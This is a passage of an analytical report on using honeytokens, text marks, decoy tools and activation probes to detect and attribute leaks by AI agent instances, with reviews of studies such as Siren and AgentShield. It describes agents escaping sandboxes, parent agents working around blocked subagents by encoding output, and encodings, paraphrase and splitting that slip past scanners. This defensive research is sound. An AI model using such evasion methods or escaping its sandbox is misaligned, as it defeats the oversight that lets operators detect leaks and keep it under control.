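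*Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) reports that no major login platform has adopted honeywords, partly because there is no standard way to add them to existing login systems. The paper cites a generator that held the most capable attackers to a success rate of 8.7%, but Huang and colleagues found that existing generators, including that family of methods, did much worse against attackers who knew a user's other passwords. Das and Kundu's comparison also shows less capable attackers succeeding more often, up to 20%, which makes little sense because a capable attacker could copy a weaker one's method. The figures for the weaker attackers are Das and Kundu's own estimates.

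### PHANTOM's test of fake credentials

Unlike a password, an access key usually sits in a file with server names, comments and account names that also have to look right. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a program that fills in these details from a profile of the organisation. For a payments company called Payflow, it might label an AWS key with the account name "payflow_payments_api_deploy", where an ordinary template would put "admin".

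Weinberg scores each fake from 0 to 1 on four qualities and combines them:

*B* = 0.20 × format + 0.30 × fit with the organisation + 0.20 × statistical normality + 0.30 × human acceptance.

Statistical normality means that the text has the usual mixture of random-looking secrets and readable words. In the test, PHANTOM and a template-based method each produced 32 fake credentials, one of each of eight kinds for each of four invented organisations.

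PHANTOM's fakes averaged 0.778 and the templates 0.576. Their format scores were almost equal, at 0.876 and 0.842, but PHANTOM's fakes scored 0.705 for fit with the organisation, compared with 0.396 for the templates. Against three simulated scanners, which are programs meant to spot fakes, PHANTOM's fakes scored 0.870 for avoiding detection and the templates 0.609.

Weinberg also reports that human acceptance rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no human judged any of the fakes. A set of rules estimated what people would think, and the percentages restate the main result as the share of fakes whose total score *B* reached 0.65.

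The test is circular in another way, because PHANTOM inserts the organisation's names into its fakes, and the scoring rules and one of the simulated scanners give points for those names. The generator and the scorer can therefore share a mistake that the test doesn't reveal. Both use 17 characters after the prefix "AKIA" in an AWS key identifier, but real ones have 16, as in Amazon's own example, AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE. A thief could pick out every PHANTOM AWS key with an ordinary pattern-matching tool. One invented organisation also runs on Google's cloud but has an Amazon region name, "us-gov-west-1".

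Matching fakes to their surroundings is still sensible, and Zeltser gives the same advice for planting them by hand. Zeltser also warns that researchers have catalogued recognisable features of the tokens Thinkst hosts, and suggests that firms facing sophisticated attackers run the service themselves. A firm could test whether its fakes are convincing by mixing them with real, expired credentials and asking security staff and several AI models to tell them apart.

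### Marks that an AI service can detect

Most marks are useful only once the leaked text turns up somewhere. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) propose checking for them at AI services, since thieves increasingly use language models to sort through stolen files. The AI company, or a relay server in front of its model, would scan incoming text for hidden identifiers and could block a request containing one before the model reads it. The same check could catch an employee pasting a marked confidential report into a public chatbot.

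They tested four ways of hiding an identifier. Three alter an existing document by replacing ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones, inserting characters that have no width, or swapping Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones. The fourth generates a new document with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. At each step the model has several likely next words, and the identifier determines which one it uses. Anyone with the same model and settings can rerun it and work out the identifier from its word choices.

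Raz and colleagues applied a dozen changes to 100 documents for each method and counted how many identifiers they could still recover. The main results were:

| Change to the text | Special spaces | Zero-width characters | Look-alike letters | GPT-2 word choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Collapsing all spacing to plain spaces | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
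| Removing formatting characters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Restoring look-alike letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Removing everything but basic English characters | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Removing punctuation and capitals | 100% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a given document, a change usually either destroyed the identifier or left it intact, so repeating it in the same form would not have helped, but combining different methods did. When GPT-2 text also carried the identifier in zero-width characters and look-alike letters, the identifier stayed readable in 97% of cases after an attacker removed both kinds of character and everything else outside basic English. Adding special spaces to this combination reduced the figure to 0%, because the clean-up deleted those spaces and ran the words together, so GPT-2 could no longer reproduce the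 word choices that encoded the identifier.

The tests did not include truncation, which matters a great deal when a passage is posted on a forum. The identifier and its length code take up 144 bits. The special-space method stores them in the first 72 gaps between words, and the look-alike-letter method stores them in roughly the first 400 characters, so a quotation from the middle of a document contains neither mark. The zero-width method spreads 72 invisible characters evenly over the document, so a 300-character quotation from a 3,000-character file would contain only about seven of them.

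A firm that only has to tell its own 1,000 instances apart can use much shorter marks. Ten zero-width characters carry 20 bits, as many as the twenty wording choices above, and all ten fit in every sentence.

The identifiers in the study are long because an AI company would be checking text for many customers at once. Each identifier is calculated from the file's name and the organisation's secret key, so nobody without the key can predict it. With ten million identifiers on the list, a random 128-bit value has a chance of about 3 in 10³² of matching one. Raz and colleagues found no false matches in 800 checks of unmarked text. To trace a leak to an instance, a firm would also include the instance's name in the calculation.

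In a second version, the AI company doesn't have to hold a list. The organisation attaches a digital signature to each identifier, and the AI company checks it with a public key. This increases the hidden data from 18 bytes to 70, and the part that identifies the file is only 32 bits long. The signature still proves whose file it is, but if one organisation marked two million files this way, about 465 pairs of files would share an identifier.

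Raz and colleagues also ran ransomware that uses a language model to choose its targets and write its code. They gave it 288 files, including two marked files with tempting names. One was named as if it contained the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet. Without the check, the ransomware encrypted its targets and wrote a ransom note in about three minutes. With the check, the relay server recognised a marked file the first time the ransomware sent one for analysis, after 63 seconds in one run and 113 in another. The server then blocked all later requests, and the ransomware encrypted no files in either run. It had sent the text of the marked files unaltered.

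The scheme needs the AI company's cooperation or control of the relay, and it can't detect a thief who runs a model on their own computer. Such a thief could also use that model to paraphrase every file before sending it elsewhere. Raz and colleagues argue that this would take time and might destroy useful details, such as passwords. Their argument is reasonable for ransomware working through thousands of files, but an AI agent paraphrases as part of its ordinary work, so these marks may disappear from an agent's leak even if nobody tries to remove them.

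The GPT-2 method writes its own text, so it can produce a decoy document but can't mark a real pricing file.

### Altered facts or altered wording

Factual details are the only marks in the text itself that regularly survive paraphrase, but false details can do damage. If a firm gives each of its 1,000 instances a slightly different discount rate, nearly all of them will work with a wrong rate, including those that never leak it. They might quote those rates to customers, and staff who read their reports would have no way of knowing which rate was true.

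Marking copies with false facts can also fail if the recipients compare them. If instances 417 and 418 work on the same contract, they may notice that their rates differ. Instance 418 might then adopt 417's figure and later leak it, and the investigator would wrongly trace the leak to 417.

Altered wording avoids these problems, because an honest agent does the same thing whichever version it reads. A firm can vary the wording in almost any file, but the mark won't identify an instance that leaks only a summary of its copy.

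An altered detail that is important enough for a leaker to repeat is usually important enough to mislead an honest reader. Changing an unimportant fact, such as the colour of a warehouse door, won't lead anyone to a bad decision, but a leaker who summarises the file will leave it out.

The firm can avoid this by varying which true facts each version includes. One version of the pricing file might mention that a customer has 14 warehouses, and another that it opened its first shop in 1987. Either fact can survive a paraphrase or translation. Each instance misses some details, so the firm has to vary only details that the task doesn't require.

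This method needs more evidence than a unique string does. With four possible details in each of five places, a file can have 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. If a leaked summary keeps two of the five details, it narrows 1,000 suspects to about 63. If the same instance leaks a second file with independently assigned details, and two of those details survive, about four innocent suspects remain along with the source. A third such leak would probably leave only the source.

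An instance that exists for a single task may never leak three times. For a very important file, the firm could therefore accept one false figure, provided that no decision depends on the copy the agents read. For example, the software that prepares contracts could take the discount rate directly from the price database, so that an altered rate in an instance's file never reaches a customer.

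## Placing decoys where honest agents do not go

A mark travels with the text, but a decoy works only if an agent accesses it, so its placement matters as much as its contents. If honest instances come across the decoy in ordinary work, an alarm is weak evidence of misbehavior. The decoy also has to be where misbehaving instances will encounter it, or it won't detect them.

On 16 September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first guidance on decoys, written for operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) reports that the 22-page document grew out of discussions with the agency's own threat hunters and penetration testers. A CISA official told Starks that decoys are a cheap way to detect an intruder already inside a network.

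*CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of CISA's example tripwires, including fake administrator credentials, decoy folders on executives' desktops, a spreadsheet called "Project_Metrics.xlsx" on a monitored shared drive, and an alert that goes off when PowerShell, a Windows command tool, runs on the computer of someone who has no need for it. CISA wants each tripwire to reflect how attackers behave, differ from normal behaviour, be visible to the organisation's existing monitoring and have a response procedure.

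The hard part with AI agents is placing a decoy that they wouldn't open during normal work. Most employees would never open "Project_Metrics.xlsx", but an agent looking for last quarter's sales might open every spreadsheet on the drive. Coding agents often run shell commands, and a single command can search ten thousand files, including decoys, in a few seconds. A decoy for agents therefore has to be outside anything the task requires, not just somewhere a person wouldn't bother to look.

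### Five places for a decoy

Many agents work in a *sandbox*, a closed-off space that limits which files, tools and network connections they can use. *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes four kinds of place outside those limits where Anthropic's honeytoken study of 3 December 2026 recommends putting decoys. These are the first four entries in this table, and the fifth is a fake tool in the agent's own tool list.

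| Place | How a misbehaving instance gets there | How an honest instance might | What ties the alarm to one instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory outside the sandbox | It escapes and searches the machine's files | Someone has shared the directory with the sandbox by mistake | A separate directory that only one sandbox could lead to |
| Extra entry in a cluster secret | It prints the whole secret | A setup script loads every entry | A separate secret for each instance |
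| Name of a server where no agent should run | It gets onto the server and a command prints the name | It takes an inventory of the network | The session in which the name appears |
| Network service outside its assignment | It scans the network and connects | It looks for a substitute when its own service fails | A separate address for each instance |
| Fake tool | It calls the tool | It misunderstands what the tool is for | The record of the call |

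In Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, a cluster secret can hold several named entries, such as a database password and an email key. A program that needs the database password reads that entry by name and not the decoy stored beside it. An intruder or a snooping agent is more likely to print every entry, including the decoy.

A server's name works as a decoy because many commands print it. If the name contains a random string, an agent that has strayed onto the server will probably include the string in its output even if it opens no files.

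It helps to put a decoy next to something valuable. For example, the coding assistant that read all of a machine's environment variables would have picked up a fake password along with the real ones. A check that rejects any output containing the fake password would then have kept the real ones from the model.

### Why each instance needs its own decoy

Each instance needs its own fake password, because one that all 1,000 instances can read doesn't show which of them leaked it. Even then, the registry identifies the right instance only if no other instance could have read that password. Sandboxes often share a machine. If 40 of them run on one machine and the firm puts all 40 fake passwords in a directory outside the sandboxes, an instance that escapes can read them all and might leak one assigned to another instance.

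Decoys inside an instance's own environment are better for identifying it. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that agents often have access to credentials, configuration files and command histories that they were never meant to read. Other instances cannot reach a fake key in instance 417's command history unless they break into its sandbox. But 417 may have an honest reason to look at that history, so placing the decoy there improves attribution while causing more false alarms.

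A shared decoy can still identify an instance if the alarm comes from the instance's own session. If a monitor detects the fake password in the output of a command that instance 417 ran, it doesn't matter that 999 other instances could have found the same password. Separate decoys are necessary when the alarm comes from somewhere else, such as a login page that a thief visits a week later.

A firm that assigns each instance its own password and also records the session where a password appears can compare the two. If the password assigned to instance 417 appears in instance 88's session, 417 may have passed it to 88, or 88 may have read it in a document where somebody else put it. If the firm had recorded only the password, it would have suspected only 417.

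### How an inference hook blocks a request

Anthropic's method raises an alert during the session. It uses inference hooks, a feature Anthropic launched in August 2026 for Claude Enterprise, its product for large organisations. The customer runs a *security server*, which checks requests before the model processes them. *Inference hooks* (2026), the launch post, presents the feature mainly as a way to keep sensitive data from reaching the model, but the same check can look for honeytokens.

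The technical documentation, Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, sets out the sequence. With a honeytoken it would run as follows:

1. Instance 417 lists the files in a directory outside its sandbox. The output contains "k7Qm2xVd", a random string that the firm planted there.
2. The application sends this output to Anthropic together with the rest of the conversation, so that the model can decide what to do next.
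3. Before the model runs, Anthropic sends the transcript to the firm's security server. A digital signature lets the server verify that the request came from Anthropic.
4. The security server searches the transcript for planted strings and answers "allow" or "deny". It has five seconds by default.
5. If the answer is "deny", the model never receives the request. The user sees a message with the reason, and Anthropic records the denial in the organisation's activity log.

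The block usually ends the instance's work. Each request includes the whole conversation, so the string goes to the security server again and triggers another denial. In Claude Code, the user has to rewind the conversation to a point before the string appeared, or start again. An instance running unattended would stay stuck, which gives an investigator time to examine it.

However, the command in step 1 has already run by the time the server receives its output. If the command copied the directory straight to an outside address and printed nothing, no string would reach the transcript for the hook to find. A firm can also have the security server check each tool call before it runs, but the call might contain only the directory's name and the outside address, so the server would need a separate rule against those.

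A honeytoken that is also a fake credential gives a second chance to detect such a leak, because the service it appears to unlock can raise an alarm when a thief tries to use the credential.

The hook would also miss a token in a screenshot, because Anthropic sends the security server text but not images. Nor does it cover models that a firm reaches through Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. If the security server fails or takes too long, the firm's settings determine whether Anthropic blocks the request or lets it through unchecked. Letting it through keeps the agents working, but a token could then pass without an alarm.

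Anthropic has released an open-source version of the security server that verifies the signatures and searches for the tokens. According to Pogorelec, the company says the server can process hundreds of megabytes of request data per second on each processor core. The company recommends random strings of at least eight characters, but short enough to stay intact when a tool cuts off long output.

Eight characters is rather few for a large firm. With 62 letters and digits, there are about 218 trillion possible strings of that length. If the firm has 1,000 tokens and its agents read a trillion characters of random-looking text, such as keys and file fingerprints, it should expect about five accidental matches. Using twelve characters would reduce this to about 0.0000003, and the longer strings would survive truncation nearly as well.

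### Siren and the replay of 1,753 sessions

Anthropic's researchers used Siren, one of the company's existing tests, to find out how often honeytokens would stop an escaping agent. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, originally designed it to show what models do when they can leave a sandbox and have something to gain by it.

Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandboxes, each deliberately weakened by a wrong setting, a logic error or a publicly known vulnerability. They cover several common kinds of isolation, including Docker containers and virtual machines, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews.

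In each scenario the model gets a routine system-maintenance task, and a file, credential or simulated internet service outside the sandbox would help it finish. The task description may add urgency or an instruction to search for what the model needs, but it never includes a request to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it. The weak sandbox runs inside a hardened virtual machine without internet access, so the model can't reach any real systems when it gets out of the sandbox.

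For the honeytoken study, the researchers took 1,753 recorded sessions. They counted 1,294 of them as escapes because a tripwire outside the inner sandbox had fired. They replayed the sessions and checked whether a honeytoken had appeared in the text the model received.

| Result | Sessions |
|---|---|
| No recorded escape | 459 |
| Escape that a honeytoken would have interrupted | 1,209 |
| Escape that no honeytoken would have interrupted | 85 |
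| Total | 1,753 |

The honeytokens would therefore have interrupted 93% of the escapes. In 11 of the 1,209 cases, the model had seen secret information before the block. Excluding those cases lowers the figure to 92.6%.

This is good evidence that agents tend to run into tokens once they are outside their sandbox. An agent that has just left generally has to look around to find what it wants, and each listing or search can return a token, even if the agent isn't attracted to the decoy and never tries to use it.

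The replay can't show how an agent would have responded to the block. The recorded sessions continued as if there had been no block, whereas a real agent might lose its session, or its parent might start another subagent and try a different route. The 93% figure includes only first interruptions, and some of those agents might have succeeded on a later attempt.

The figure also doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary company. Siren's designers made the holes themselves and knew what lay behind each one, whereas a company has to place its tokens without knowing where its sandbox will fail. An agent that escapes by an unexpected route may not find any. The company can test this by having its security staff break out of the sandbox in various ways and counting how many tokens they find.

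The sessions were also unusual because agents escaped in 74% of them. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reach outside in only a fifth to a third of Siren's scenarios, so the replay must have used other models or a selection of sessions with many escapes. The newest models might explore less on their way to a target and so pass fewer tokens.

The 93% figure doesn't measure false alarms either. Those depend on how often an agent comes across a token while doing what it should, which is hard to measure well in a sandbox built to tempt agents to leave it.

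### Subagents, and outsiders who hold a token

A parent instance may send a subagent to search a directory that the parent never reads. If the subagent reads a token, the hook blocks the subagent's next request, and the parent sees only that its subagent failed. Anthropic's researchers warn that the parent may then try to get around the error, for example by having the next subagent encode its output.

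A server that searches for exact strings misses tokens that an agent has encoded. In Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, "k7Qm2xVd" becomes "azdRbTJ4VmQ=". The server could also search for each token's three possible Base64 forms, which depend on where the token falls in the file. But an agent can reverse the text, put a space after each letter or invent a code, and nobody can list every possibility.

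Anthropic's program therefore copies the token into the error message that the subagent returns. If the parent includes this message in its next request, the hook blocks the parent too, before it can send another subagent. The same may happen to the parent's parent.

This creates a series of alarms about one token. The earliest normally comes from the instance that read the decoy, while the later ones come from instances that read only an error message. An investigator who treated every instance that set off an alarm as an offender would accuse innocent ones. The firm also has to keep those error messages out of logs that its other agents read, or an agent fixing an unrelated fault could trigger the alarm.

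Someone outside the firm can exploit the block. Suppose a thief finds "k7Qm2xVd" and puts it in a support request to the firm. Any instance that reads the request stops working and stays blocked as long as the string remains in its conversation. The thief could send the same string to hundreds of instances. The signature doesn't prevent this, because the requests do come from Anthropic and the thief has influenced only their contents.

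The damage stays within one organisation because each customer's tokens apply only to its own traffic. The customer can restore service by replacing the exposed token, which is quick if every decoy has a different one. A customer that has used the same token everywhere must change it in every directory, secret and server name, and its decoys are useless until it finishes.

An attack like this can also reveal an earlier leak. If instance 88 has never left its sandbox and its transcript shows the token arriving in a customer's message, then 88 is innocent, but somebody outside has a string that existed only in a forbidden directory. The firm can use the registry to find which directory held the token, then look for whoever read it earlier.

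### AgentShield's fake tools

An agent doesn't have to leave its sandbox to find a fake tool. The tool appears in the list that the agent receives at the start, and the record of the call identifies the instance at once. Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested fake tools against prompt injection, together with two other defences:

- Three fake tools, including "export_all_user_data" and "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", which return an error if an agent calls them. Rassul and Rashid chose blatant names so that honest agents would leave them alone.
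- Five fake credentials, among them a key, a password and a database address. A monitor raises an alarm if one appears in a tool call.
- A list of approved values for the real tools. Money may go only to known accounts, for instance, and email only to approved domains.

The list of approved values catches an agent using real tools with the wrong recipient. It isn't a decoy, because honest agents use those tools all the time.

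Rassul and Rashid ran the defences in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. They wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Sorani Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. The main test used 128 of these in each of the four environments, or 512 runs per model, on four models that are now old. The percentages below are the share of attacks that raised an alarm:

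| Model | All | English | Kurdish | Arabic | Mixed | Alarms from fake tools | Alarms from approved-value list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 45.3% | 34.4% | 39.1% | 32.8% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 35.9% | 39.1% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 26.6% | 24.3% | 25.8% | 26.6% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 26.6% | 24.7% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 8 | 106 |

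The rates are low partly because the models ignored most of the attacks, which left nothing to detect. For attacks that the agent followed, Rassul and Rashid report much higher rates of 90.7% (117 of 129) on GPT-4o-mini and 100% (all 125) on GPT-5-mini. But elsewhere in the paper, they report no successful attacks on GPT-5-mini in 512 runs without a defence, and a 10% success rate on GPT-4o-mini, or about 51 attacks. The two sets of figures must use different definitions of success, so it isn't clear what the 90.7% and 100% measure.

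The approved-value list produced 458 alarms across the four models, and the fake tools only 82. Most of AgentShield's performance therefore comes from the list, which is an ordinary restriction on real tools. The fake credentials produced no alarms in the standard tests because the agents never opened the files that contained them, although the credentials did catch some agents in separate attacks aimed at stealing credentials. The results for fake credentials mainly show that a decoy does little when agents don't encounter it.

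With GPT-4o-mini, the traps raised an alarm on 45.3% of English attacks and 34.4% of Kurdish ones, a gap of 10.9 percentage points. Rassul and Rashid give 6.4 points as the largest gap, apparently from repeated trials in two of the four environments. The difference is hard to interpret because the traps may have missed more Kurdish attacks, or the model may have followed fewer of them. Watching tool calls still has a clear advantage over reading the incoming text, since one filter that Rassul and Rashid tested for comparison flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish inputs as attacks.

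AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 runs without attacks, all on GPT-4o-mini. Rassul and Rashid calculate that the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.79%, which could still mean up to 790 false alarms in 100,000 runs. But the 485 runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each, and if repeating a task gives much the same result, the upper limit is closer to 3.8%.

They also tried 48 attacks that assumed some knowledge of the defences, in about 1,720 runs. Of the 84 attacks that succeeded, seven escaped detection, all on Llama and DeepSeek. Llama sometimes put spaces in a bank account number, so the exact comparison missed it, and DeepSeek put stolen credentials into a field that the defences did not check.

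Rassul and Rashid add that agents called the fake tools 87 times even after a warning that they were traps. But that is also the total for all the attacks in this part of the study, and at least one of those told the agent to call a fake tool by name, so the figure doesn't show how well a warning works. A real attacker who knows the tools are fake would be unlikely to ask for them, and a model that recognises such blatant names as a trap can avoid them without being told to.

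AgentShield's main weakness is that it misses attacks that use only approved tools and recipients. If the hidden instructions tell the agent to email the pricing file to a supplier on the approved list, AgentShield does not flag the message. Only a mark in the file could later show which instance sent it.

### A decoy that asks questions

Thinkst, the company behind Canarytokens, announced a decoy for AI agents called Agent Provocateur in September 2026. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes it as a fake web server on a company's network that offers to help any agent that contacts it. When the agent replies, the server raises an alarm and sends questions, such as what the agent plans to do next, which username it is running under and what its machine's network address is. The server's messages follow a script, although they are written to look as if they come from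 a language model.

Thinkst, which sells the product, reports that attacking agents fell for it every time in the company's own tests, run on a network it designed with a range of open and leading commercial models. The tests measured only how often attacking agents make contact with a decoy. A company that runs its own agents also needs to know how often honest agents make contact with one.

Asking an agent to identify itself could help with attribution, but Thinkst found that one agent had invented the SSH key it gave in reply. If an agent invents a username that happens to belong to another instance, an investigator who believes it will accuse the wrong one. The network's record of where the connection came from is safer evidence, and the agent's answers are better used as leads to check against it.

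Thinkst and CISA's guidance both use the term *breadcrumbs* for information that leads to a decoy. Thinkst suggests placing breadcrumbs on shared drives or an internal wiki. These places make sense against an outside attacker, but a firm's own agents may read the wiki every day. A helpful-looking page about a service for agents is likely to attract honest ones looking for help.

Breadcrumbs are more useful for tracing if each gives a different address. A firm could put one in each instance's command history, so that a visit to instance 417's address shows that somebody read that instance's breadcrumb. CISA also warns that decoys must not give attackers a way into real systems, which matters here because the server responds to anything that connects to it.

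### When honest agents explore

An agent may look outside its assignment because it is trying hard to finish. It may search the rest of the machine for a missing configuration file it needs, or try another database when its own is down. In either case, it can set off a decoy without being hijacked or intending to leak anything.

Siren gives some idea of how common this is. O’Rahilly and Kaviani distinguish between an agent reaching outside the sandbox, using what it finds there, and using it without a reasonable belief that this is allowed, and they count only the last as misaligned. 杨 reports that the Claude 5.5 models and Claude Mythos 5.2 reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were between 0.6% and 1.6%. Claude Mythos 5 had a rate of 25.8%, and Mythos 5.1 had a rate of 12.7%.

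Among the newer models, then, at most about one in 13 runs that reached outside went on to misaligned use. The others had still crossed a boundary, and the firm would want to know about the security hole they used. But if the firm treated every contact with a decoy as evidence of a compromised instance, most of its accusations would be false. These rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the model, and honest exploration should be rarer in ordinary work.

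O'Rahilly and Kaviani added a description of the sandbox and its limits to the model's instructions, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access to something. This reduced the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. The rate fell to about 2% or less for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2.

For the sales agents, the statement might read: "Work only in the contracts folder and use only the three tools listed. If you need anything else, stop and report what is missing." It shouldn't name the decoys, because a dishonest instance would learn from a list of forbidden directories which ones to avoid, and an honest one might look inside them out of curiosity.

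The statement also makes the remaining alarms more informative, because an honest instance that has read it has less reason to search elsewhere, while an instance following an attacker's hidden instructions may ignore it. An investigator can also check whether the instance received the statement. If someone left it out of a subagent's instructions, the alarm is weaker evidence against that subagent.

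O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested two further measures: a tool the model could use to report weaknesses in its sandbox, and Claude's auto mode, which checks each action before it runs. With all three measures together, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. The reporting tool is also useful alongside decoys, because if an instance finds a hole and reports it, the investigator already has an innocent explanation if an alarm goes off.

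Bad placement will cause some false alarms, and a firm can find many of these in advance. Inference hooks have a shadow mode, in which the security server returns its verdicts but Anthropic blocks nothing. The firm can run its ordinary work this way for a few weeks and examine every alarm. If a nightly backup check keeps reading the decoy directory, the firm should move the decoy. Exempting the backup agent from the alarms would be easier, but that agent could then read everything in the directory unnoticed.

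## Watching what leaves

A mark or a fake credential helps an investigator only if somebody sees it after it has moved. Suppose instance 417 uses a web tool to post a paragraph of the pricing file on a forum. The model writes the paragraph, the agent's software passes it to the tool, the tool sends it over an encrypted connection, and the forum publishes it. The firm can look for its mark at each of these stages, and it can sometimes look inside the model before the model writes any text.

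| Where the firm looks | What it can see | How soon | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Activity that resembles earlier leaks | Before the model writes | Whoever runs the model |
| The model's output | The full text | As the model writes | The firm's own software or the model's host |
| Arguments of a tool call | The address, command or text going to the tool | Before the tool runs | The software that runs the tools |
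| Network traffic | Destination, time and size, but the text only if the firm can decrypt it | During the transfer | The firm's network staff |
| The service a fake credential seems to unlock | Which credential, when, from what address and for what purpose | Seconds to hours after use | The service, which has to log the attempt |
| In public | The text as published | Days later, or never | Whoever finds it |

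A match in the output or in a tool call identifies the instance immediately, because it is already known whose session is being checked. Network records are less precise. If 40 sandboxes share a machine, the records may show only the machine's address. Once the paragraph is on the forum, only the mark connects it to instance 417.

But a match inside the firm doesn't always show that the text is going to the wrong place. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, recorded what teams of agents disclosed in seven places, including tool calls, logs and saved files. Only reads from shared memory and messages between agents identified a recipient. If a marked sentence turns up in a log, the firm still has to work out who can read the log.

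Network monitoring can miss some leaks. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent may send data through a legitimate encrypted service, where the contents are hidden and the destination looks normal. Raz and colleagues note that data can also leave through personal devices or by being pasted into a browser.

### Matching text

The simplest check searches outgoing text for the marks in circulation. It fails if the agent has encoded the text, so a better scanner first converts common encodings to a standard form:

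1. It collects the text of the output or tool call, including any text inside structured arguments.
2. It keeps the original and makes a cleaned copy without invisible characters, extra spaces or hyphens. It needs both, because cleaning would delete a mark made of invisible characters.
3. It looks for stretches that could be Base64, hexadecimal (which writes each byte as two characters from 0–9 and a–f) or web-address encoding, and decodes them. It repeats this a few times in case the agent has encoded the text twice.
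4. It searches every version for every mark.
5. If it finds one, it records the mark, the instance, the call and the destination.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, with 20 attempts per encoding. Attacks that asked for a secret in hexadecimal succeeded 75% of the time, and those that asked for it in Base64 succeeded 50% of the time, with or without a plain search for the secret. Both rates fell to zero when the scanner also decoded the text. But the scanner couldn't decode ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and every ROT13 attack got through.

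GPT-4o could write only some codes correctly, which limited the attacker's choice. An agent that can run programs doesn't have this limit. Encryption, private codes, paraphrase and translation all defeat the scanner. Splitting a mark between two messages also works if the scanner checks each message separately.

Detecting protected information is often the hardest part of stopping a leak. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that removes protected details only when the recipient isn't entitled to them. It reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%, and in 95.5% of the remaining cases its detector had missed the detail.

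A scanner can also miss an exact copy of a mark because it never reads that part of the call. Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing*, the manual for a tool that tests agents, describes searching the agent's output and tool calls, as well as whatever arrives at a server the tester controls. grith's *Canary tokens* documents a narrower check:

| Action by the agent | What grith scans |
|---|---|
| Web request | The method and the web address |
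| Network connection | The address and port |
| Running a command or program | The command and its arguments |
| Writing to a file | The file's name and location |
| Reading a file | Nothing |

This check would find a marked customer name in a web address, where EchoLeak put its stolen data, but not in the body of a web request, where uploaded files normally travel. A firm should therefore test its scanner by sending a harmless mark through every kind of call its agents can make.

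### Reading the model before it writes

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tried to detect a leak before there was any text to search. They studied agents that hold passwords or keys in the same context as untrusted web pages and emails, and built three monitors: a probe, a honeytoken detector and a running estimate of leakage.

The probe reads the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It works in three steps:

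1. When the model has read the credentials and the latest request, but has not begun its answer, the probe takes the activations at the end of the prompt from the last quarter of the model's layers. Activations at the password itself would be no use if the password came first, because the model computes them before it reaches the attacker's instructions.
2. For each layer, the probe calculates how unusual the activations are:

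   *d* = √ Σ (*z*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)² / *σ*ᵢ²

Here *z*ᵢ is the current value of one activation, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are its average and standard deviation over 500 honest prompts.
3. A small neural network combines the distances from all these layers into one score. If the score is too high, the system stops the request.

Chauhan and Revankar tested the probe on four small open models: two sizes of Qwen-2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On the larger Qwen model, the probe scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen honest prompt 99.8% of the time. Four methods that read the output text did so 73% to 90% of the time. The probe raised false alarms on 1.5% of honest prompts, and the text methods on 8% to 18%. The probe also kept working when the attacker asked for encoded output, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

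These figures may overstate how well the probes work. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a program could do nearly as well on the usual test without looking at the model. Using only the text's length and its position in the conversation, it scored between 91% and 98% on the same measure. When they removed the attack from a conversation and changed nothing else, standard probes still flagged a median of 80% of the harmless versions. Training on matched pairs of conversations, with and without the attack, cut that to 17%.

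Chauhan and Revankar took their attacks from public test collections and compared them with a separate set of honest prompts, so their probe could have learned a difference between the collections unrelated to credentials. They matched the honest prompts to the tasks, which reduces this risk, and they call for independent checks of such high scores.

Probes can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and an agent's context is often very long.

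A probe can monitor a model in real time with little loss of speed. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, ran a probe on every token (a word or part of a word) that Reflection AI's Beam model read or wrote. With one additional graphics processor for the probe, the service lost 0.6% of its output speed at 64 simultaneous users. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of honest sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. The probe detects help with hacking, so these detection rates don't carry over to leaks.

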